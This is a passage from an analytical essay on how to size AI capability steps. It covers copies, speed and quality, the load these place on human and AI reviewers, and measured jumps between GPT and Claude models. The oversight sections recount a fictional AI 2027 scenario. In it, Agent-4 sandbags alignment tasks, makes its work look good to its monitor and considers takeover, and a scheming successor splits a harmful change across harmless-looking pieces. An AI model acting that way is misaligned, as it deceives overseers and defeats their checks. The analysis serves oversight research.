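The first three factors multiply to about 52, and the loss of diversity roughly halves this to 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25. A more detailed breakdown gave 417, which they thought was too high, and a survey that asked researchers directly led to 24.

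*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the forecast chains many intuitive guesses together, so confidence in the final result should be much lower than confidence in any single guess. (Amdahl's law is the rule that the parts of a process nobody speeds up limit how fast the whole can go.) Kokotajlo and Lifland largely accept this objection, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

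The same month, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before that point. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

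The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's next update shortened its timelines slightly. Lifland, interviewed in August 2026 for AXRP's *50* (2026), said the team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years, and that a detailed scenario can be valuable even if that particular one is unlikely. The scenario's dates and multipliers are therefore best read as an illustration of how a step could combine copies, speed and quality.

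### The parallelisation penalty

Kokotajlo and Lifland value a thirtyfold increase in speed at 7 and a thirtyfold increase in copies at 3. Copies are worth less because they can duplicate each other's work, have to coordinate, and sometimes have to wait for one another. Economists often model this with a power law, in which the labour of *N* copies working at speed *s* is

*L* = *s* × *N*<sup>λ</sup>

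The exponent λ sets the parallelisation penalty. With λ = 1 there is no penalty, and a lower λ makes extra copies worth less. In forum discussions of AI forecasts, one participant treated 0.4 as about the lowest published value, and another gave 0.55 as a median guess. The table compares 1,000 copies at normal speed with a single copy that works 1,000 times as fast.

| | Labour, in copies at normal speed |
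|---|---|
| 1,000 copies, λ = 0.4 | 1,000<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 16 |
| 1,000 copies, λ = 0.55 | 1,000<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 45 |
| One copy, 1,000 times as fast | 1,000 |

The fast copy does between 22 and 63 times as much research as the many slower copies combined. A step described only as "a thousand times more labour" could therefore produce very different amounts of research.

A single exponent probably can't hold over such a wide range. At λ = 0.4, a tenfold increase in staff is worth as much as making everyone work 2.5 times as fast, which sounds reasonable. But the same exponent implies that 1,000 researchers achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. People also disagree about whether λ should include the shortage of computing power for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 3 for 30 times as many researchers implies an exponent of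 about 0.32, partly because it includes that shortage.

A power law also assumes that enough extra copies can always speed up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the speed of progress is limited at any given time. A robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers it hired, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar limits, since some experiments need the results of earlier ones and a million researchers need a way to avoid repeating each other's work.

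Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs immediately. Better coordination tools, such as Anthropic's agent teams, would further raise the number of agents that can usefully work together. How fast that number can rise has barely been studied. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

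The penalty also depends on the type of work. It is almost zero for a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, which METR doesn't count as a thousand-hour task. When each stage of a thousand-hour task depends on the one before, more copies barely help, but more speed does.

Developers can also run fewer copies at higher speed without training a new model. According to the AI 2027 supplement, 1,000 of the specialised chips it imagines for 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast arrangement produces about a fifteenth as many tokens, but each copy is 30 times as fast. Having 440 times as many copies multiplies research output by about 11 if the exponent λ on the number of copies is 0.4, and by about 28 if it is 0.55. The fast arrangement therefore does more research at the lower exponent and about the same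 at the higher one. An overseer would face a very different problem in each case, even though the model, the chips and the index would be the same.

### More copies mean more to review

In AI 2027, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. The scenario's chart lists human thinking speed as 10 words a second. If 200,000 copies thought in words at 30 times that speed, they would produce 60 million words a second. About 14 million people would have to read around the clock at 250 words a minute to keep up.

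Current numbers are much smaller than those in AI 2027, but checking the work already strains human reviewers. The nine agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project did a total of 800 hours of work in five days. If each agent did in an hour what takes a person three hours, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, one reviewer would need 240 hours, or six working weeks, to check those five days of output. In its later project on alignment failures, Anthropic had a model search the transcripts for cheating.

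Reviewing a whole company also takes time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and if Anthropic's pace of progress really had doubled, the company made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in 22 weeks. Human review can still be thorough at this scale, but the verdicts come late. If reviewers hurry to keep up, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, their verdicts will also be less accurate.

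Giving the overseer more copies can solve much of this problem. Reviewers can read separate transcripts in parallel, so ten times as many reviewers can read about ten times as much. This gives oversight an advantage, because the parallelisation penalty reduces how much the successor's extra copies add to its research but mostly doesn't apply to review. If each new piece of work is no harder to check than before, a step that consists only of more copies should leave the overseer's accuracy about the same, provided the developer pays for the additional reviewers.

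Monitoring Agent-4 could take fairly little computing power. AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that a monitor needing a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4 could check a tenth of Agent-4's computation with 1% of the company's computing power. That is correct if Agent-4 uses all of the company's computing power, but the Compute Forecast gives research agents only 6%, in which case the same 1% would be enough to check everything. However, a monitor that needs less computing power because it is smaller is probably also a worse judge. In the scenario, Agent-2 helps keep the human monitors' workload manageable, but using it widens the gap in ability between supervisor and supervised.

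Extra reviewers help less when they share the same blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain fault 20% of the time. Three reviewers would all miss it only 0.8% of the time if their misses were independent, but three copies that miss it for the same reason are no better than one. Trammell notes that copies of current models have highly correlated biases, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. A developer would do better with a mixed group of overseers, including people, than with more copies of the predecessor.

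Splitting up the review also fails when the fault is in how the pieces fit together. A thousand reviewers who each check one hour's work from a thousand-hour project may approve every part and miss that the parts rest on contradictory assumptions. A scheming successor could spread a harmful change across many pieces of work that each look harmless. Finding it would take a reviewer who can keep the whole project in mind, and adding more copies doesn't give any of them that ability.

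### More speed leaves less time to react

The faster an AI works, the less time an overseer has to find a problem and stop it. At 50 times human speed, Agent-4 does more than four months of round-the-clock work between 6 p.m. on a Friday and 9 a.m. on a Monday. METR finds that current agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Even at five times human speed, an agent would do about 13 days of such work over the same weekend.

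Running the overseer as fast as the AI solves the problem if the overseer can act on its own, but not if a person has to approve the result. Suppose a project takes 100 hours at human speed, including two hours for human approvals. An AI 50 times as fast does the other 98 hours of work in just under two, so the project takes about four hours, half of it spent on approvals. The speed-up is only about 25-fold. A company in a race would be under pressure to drop the approvals or to let the AI continue while it waits for them. Letting the AI continue is safe only if people can undo whatever it did before they answered.

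A developer can also slow the successor down, since its speed depends partly on how the developer allocates chips. This makes a step in speed less dangerous than the same step in quality, provided the developer is willing to give up the faster research. Greenblatt prefers fast, numerous AIs to cleverer ones for a similar reason.

Some of what looks like a step in speed may be a step in quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their 30-fold figure by how quickly the AI completes tasks, regardless of how quickly it produces words, and METR's observation also concerns completed tasks. A model that wastes less time on bad ideas will finish sooner on the same chips. Running the overseer faster wouldn't make up for a step in quality.

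### Higher quality can put the work beyond the reviewer

Forecasters sometimes convert researcher quality into an equivalent number of copies to put both on one scale. For example, they might estimate that improving researchers by one standard deviation is worth as much as tripling their number, and that this makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Repeating the calculation gives a multiplier for any level of ability. Critics doubt that this works above the human range, because a much cleverer researcher might produce in a month what no number of ordinary ones could.

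Even a correct conversion would be misleading for oversight. Tripling the number of researchers produces more work of the same kind, and an overseer who could check the earlier work can still check each new piece. Making the researchers cleverer may raise output by the same amount, but the overseer may be unable to follow the work. Extra time and copies can help an overseer check a long argument step by step, but they help much less when the overseer doesn't understand a step or can't think of the objection that would defeat it.

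In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 and Agent-4 both reason partly in internal states that they never write out as words, and Agent-3 understands Agent-4's internal states no better than people understand Agent-3's. Agent-4 has also learned to make its work look good to Agent-3. Copies of Agent-3 still read every line of code Agent-4 writes, but they aren't capable enough to judge all of it.

Agent-3 eventually catches Agent-4 deceiving the company, using tests that don't require it to follow Agent-4's work. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that they had been using some of their ability to underperform. Probes of Agent-4's internal states also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that a real company would not catch such a model. In the scenario, OpenBrain's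 leaders hesitate even after this discovery, because all the evidence is circumstantial and their Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

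## GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 sized by each unit

Unlike the fictional steps in AI 2027, the jumps between OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) are real, and researchers have measured them in several of the units in use. Neither jump is strictly a capability step, because OpenAI released other models in between, but these are probably the jumps people know best. Ho and colleagues suggest using the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit. On their index, the early reasoning model o1-mini is half that distance above GPT-4.

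The table's last two rows are older tests. MMLU covers general knowledge and HumanEval covers programming.

| Unit | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in operations | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Perhaps 6 to 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 70× | 3× to 4× |
| METR's time horizon, 2025 tasks | 8.9 seconds | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 5.2 doublings | 4.7 doublings |
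| The same, in minutes | 0.15 | 5.4 | 138 | +5.3 | +133 |
| METR's time horizon, January 2026 tasks | 8.9 seconds (2025 tasks) | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 4.6 doublings | 5.9 doublings |
| Epoch's index, original scale | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | +0.61 | +0.99 |
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points higher | +42 points | A few points |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% | +67 points | +26 points |

The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is far larger than the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in training compute and on the two old tests. The jump to GPT-5 is larger on Epoch's index and far larger in minutes of METR's time horizon. The two jumps are close in doublings of the time horizon, and which is larger depends on the version of METR's tasks used.

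Chatbot Arena's preference ratings cover at most the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because the site opened in 2023, three years after GPT-3 came out. They therefore can't show whether that step was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### A successor with less training compute

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, gives the compute figure for GPT-3, which covers pretraining of the largest version. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware OpenAI used and how long training took. By these figures, GPT-4 used 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, or about three of Anthropic's old fourfold steps.

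OpenAI raised training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation before GPT-5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which was about five months older. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training so effective that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. Epoch thinks OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because doing the same at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments than competitive pressure allowed.

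Epoch's figures for GPT-5's compute are hard to reconcile. Its database puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would limit GPT-5 to about three times GPT-4's compute. But Ho and colleagues say GPT-5 used about a fifth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4. If Grok 4 used at least as much as its predecessor, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>), GPT-5 used at least 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than four times GPT-4. The GPT-4.5 estimate is weaker because Epoch inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Either way, GPT-5 is only about one fourfold step above GPT-4.

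The two jumps are closer in size when measured in effective compute. Anthropic's 2024 policy put the gain from better algorithms at 2.8-fold a year. Over the 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, that compounds to about 18-fold, which multiplied by the 70-fold increase in raw compute gives roughly 1,200-fold. Over the 2.4 years to GPT-5, it compounds to about 12-fold, for a total increase of 36- to 52-fold. If the new post-training methods were worth a further factor of ten, as Epoch estimates, the total is 360- to 520-fold. That is about 9 doublings, compared with about 10 for the jump to GPT-4. Most of the difference in raw compute disappears, but only because of the two rough factors for better methods.

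Raw compute is a worse measure of the short step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, because training compute fell while Epoch AI's published index score rose from 136.5 to 150. When the index launched, a rise of that size corresponded to between two and three doublings of METR's time horizon. Under a safety policy that triggered tests based only on raw compute, GPT-5 would have counted as a step backwards.

### Equal in doublings, 25 times larger in minutes

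Epoch AI compared the models' time horizons soon after GPT-5's release and found a 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These are 5.2 and 4.7 doublings, close enough that errors in the horizon estimates could reverse their order. GPT-3's horizon of 8.9 seconds appears in *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's original data.

GPT-4 gained about 5 minutes over GPT-3, and GPT-5 gained 133 minutes over GPT-4, 25 times as many. Lewis puts the ratio at about 30 and treats it as another sign that readers shouldn't interpret minutes as amounts of capability.

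METR's January 2026 revision reversed the order in doublings, making the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged suite. GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214, so the jump between them grew to 5.9 doublings. METR didn't re-run GPT-3, which would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Combining GPT-3's old figure with GPT-4's new one gives a jump of 4.6 doublings. If GPT-3 had fallen by the same 35% as GPT-4, that jump would be 5.2 doublings, still smaller than the jump to GPT-5. METR's March correction shifted the January figures again, but probably not by enough to change the order, since it moved Opus 4.5 by only 8%.

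None of the three models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, a natural result of adding tasks without rigid rules for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts that it now estimates a slightly different quantity.

### Larger on the index, smaller to users

On Ho and colleagues' index, the jump to GPT-5 was a little under twice as large as the jump to GPT-4, though they noted that many people had found it less impressive. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford described an early consensus that the model was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt saw no noticeable gain in mathematical work, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson didn't find it good at predicting elections.

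Ho and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that OpenAI released many more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so people had already got used to much of the improvement. They scored GPT-4o at 1.76, GPT-4.5 at 2.08 and o3 at 2.48. Someone who switched to GPT-5 from GPT-4o gained 0.85 units, more than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while someone who switched from o3 gained 0.13, about a fifth of that jump. Both could describe their experience accurately and still disagree about whether GPT-5 was a big improvement.

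The other explanation is that the index is unreliable for early models because few of their scores are available. The main version of the index uses only data from 2023 onwards, and Ho and colleagues had to add older results to place GPT-3 on it. METR's data gives some support to this explanation. Ho and colleagues found that, across the models in both datasets, one unit on the index corresponds to about 5.3 doublings of the time horizon. At that rate the jump to GPT-5 should be 5.3 doublings, and METR's two suites gave 4.7 and 5.9. The jump to GPT-4 should be only 3.2 doublings, but METR's figures give 4.6 to 5.2. The two measures therefore agree about GPT-5 but not about GPT-3, where both have the least data. They also use different models for GPT-3, since METR tested davinci-002 and Epoch used scores from text-davinci-001.

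Lewis thinks the sparse data is a poor excuse, since the index was built to link models across a wide range with few shared tests. Lewis's own explanation is that the intervals come from the assumed curve, so they need not match how impressive a model seems. The current index starts around GPT-4, which hides the problem without solving it. Hardly anyone has a firm opinion on whether GPT-5 is the midpoint between o3 and GPT-5.2, so nobody objects when the index puts it there.

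Both accounts are probably partly right. If the index and the time horizon agree from GPT-4 onwards, the index's spacing isn't arbitrary over that range, though the agreement could also come from the flaw Lewis suspects they share. People's impressions of GPT-5 are weak evidence against either measure, because they were comparing it with whichever model they had used the week before.

### Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview

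Anthropic's step between two successive models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, took two months in early 2026. The published measurements of it use different units, but each can be converted into months of progress at the pace of that measure's earlier trend.

| Measure | Size of the step | Months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | At least 0.4 doublings | About 1 or more |
| Anthropic's index (AECI) | About 8 points | About 7 |
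| Epoch's index, converted to time horizon | 2.86 doublings | About 8 |

The figure for Anthropic's index comes from the Opus 4.7 system card, which put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year. Two months on that trend would have added 2.3 points, so the whole step is about 8 points if Opus 4.6 was on the line. The other two rows use METR's doubling time of 89 days. METR's wide interval for Mythos Preview allows a step of up to 2.2 doublings, or about six months.

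One measure suggests slower progress than usual, and two suggest that Anthropic fitted seven or eight months of progress into two months. The most likely reason they disagree is that METR's suite had only five tasks long enough to test Mythos Preview, while the indices could draw on many harder tests. Compute can't settle the question, because Anthropic doesn't publish it. Epoch had to estimate it from benchmark scores for several earlier Claude models, and doing the same for Mythos Preview would only repeat what the indices already show.

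### Paid freelance work

All of these tests have answers that a program or a marking scheme can check. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

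The success rate roughly doubled between the two Claude models, from 21% to 41.3%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that ability doubled. The odds of success rose about 2.6-fold, or 169 Elo points, and the share of failed projects fell by only about a quarter, from 79% to 59%. The rise from 2.5% to 21% is slightly smaller in percentage points, but it is more than an eightfold increase. A client who needs reliable work would probably care most about the failures, while someone selling cheap drafts might care most about the successes.

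The index also counts a small project the same as a large one. Two models that each complete a fifth of the projects could earn very different amounts if one model completes mostly expensive projects.

### Why the measures disagree

The most extreme reversals come from the choice of axis. When a quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so the latest large jump nearly always looks biggest on a linear axis. Lewis points out that, in minutes, the midpoint between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 is roughly o3. Similarly, the jump in compute to GPT-4 was far larger as a multiple than the jump to GPT-5, but the jump to GPT-5 added two to three times as many operations. Multiples are better for predicting performance, which tends to improve by similar amounts with each doubling of compute, but the electricity bill depends on the number of operations.

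Each test also has a limited range. GPT-3 scored 0% on HumanEval, and the test can't show how far below the easiest problem its ability was. After GPT-4, only 33 points were left for GPT-5 to gain. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* makes this point in reply to a *New Scientist* article that had found a smaller leap on many benchmarks. When Obsolete asked which ones, Alex Wilkins, who wrote the article, named MMLU and HumanEval. Epoch tried to avoid the problem by comparing the models on tests that were prominent in each period and that the older model had struggled with. It found dramatic gains for both jumps, but choosing tests that way made large gains almost certain.

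The measured step can depend as much on the mix of tasks as on their range. When scores are converted into odds, as Lewis suggests for any benchmark, GPT-5 is about 340 Elo points ahead of GPT-4 on HumanEval and about 1,200 points ahead on the OTIS Mock AIME, where GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 91%. Reasoning models are especially good at competition maths, so someone who never needs it would have seen a much smaller jump.

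The same set of questions can give different step sizes depending on how answers are scored. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 615 open-ended business questions. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the average score with partial credit rose 23.3 percentage points, from 63.9% to 87.2%, while the share of complete answers rose 34.4 points, from 13.2% to 47.6%. Partial credit makes GPT-5.4 seem close to the maximum score, although more than half of its answers were incomplete.

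Results also depend on the tools and budget that testers give a model. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with two sets of test software and got horizons of 9.2 and 6.0 minutes, a difference of 0.6 doublings. On Epoch's index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a budget of 32,000 tokens for it. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that 4.4-point gap is nearly a doubling of the time horizon. Budgets have also grown over time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists Epoch's runs of the main FrontierMath set with a limit of 100,000 tokens between March and July 2025 and a limit of a million by November. Comparing scores from before and after that change could mix the effect of a better model with the effect of a tenfold larger token limit.

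Unlike the other units, compute measures what went into a model rather than what came out, and even the inputs are hard to define. The usual figure covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch therefore thinks GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, though it took less compute to train. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and there is no agreed rule on whether to count the large model's training.

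### Money as a measure

Lewis concludes that money is the least bad measure. The amount a customer would pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to that customer, though not how much more capable the new model is. Using money avoids having to define capability, and money is a ratio scale. It also partly solves the problem of the task mix, because it weights each task by what people will pay for it instead of by whether someone wrote a test for it. Lewis has other economic effects in mind too, such as a rise in unemployment, which needs much less interpretation than an index score of 300.

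But money can exaggerate small differences in ability. Lewis notes that the best footballers run only slightly faster than ordinary professionals but can earn orders of magnitude more. This may be partly because football gives most of its rewards to the winners. If the same holds for AI, a slightly better model could take most of the market.

The gap in sales also depends on how well buyers can judge capability. In one of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will hire each about equally often. Buyers who can't tell two models apart may likewise choose them about equally often, even when the capability step is large.

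The available figures are also hard to interpret. *METR Time Horizons* observes that AI companies' revenue, effective compute and time horizons were all growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, and leans towards calling this a coincidence. Revenue also grows when more people buy the same model, so a year's tenfold rise can't be divided into steps between models without knowing how many customers were new. Prices have similar problems, because competition or lower running costs could make a better model cheaper than the one it replaces. Lewis acknowledges several such problems, including subsidised demand and the slow spread of new technology through the economy.

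A direct test would ask the same customers what they would pay for each of two models on the same work. In an invented example, a law firm would pay $1,000 a month for the older model and $1,600 for the newer one, while a shop that uses the models only to draft emails would pay $20 for either. The step is worth $600 a month to the law firm and nothing to the shop, so the average still depends on which customers the survey includes.

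The main drawback of economic measures for bootstrapping is timing. Buyers can value a model only after using it, but a developer has to size a step before trusting the successor with anything important. Lewis calls economic measures lagging indicators, though forecasters could extrapolate their trends. Some of the most capable models also never go on sale, and the work that matters most to the plan, alignment research inside the company, has no market price.
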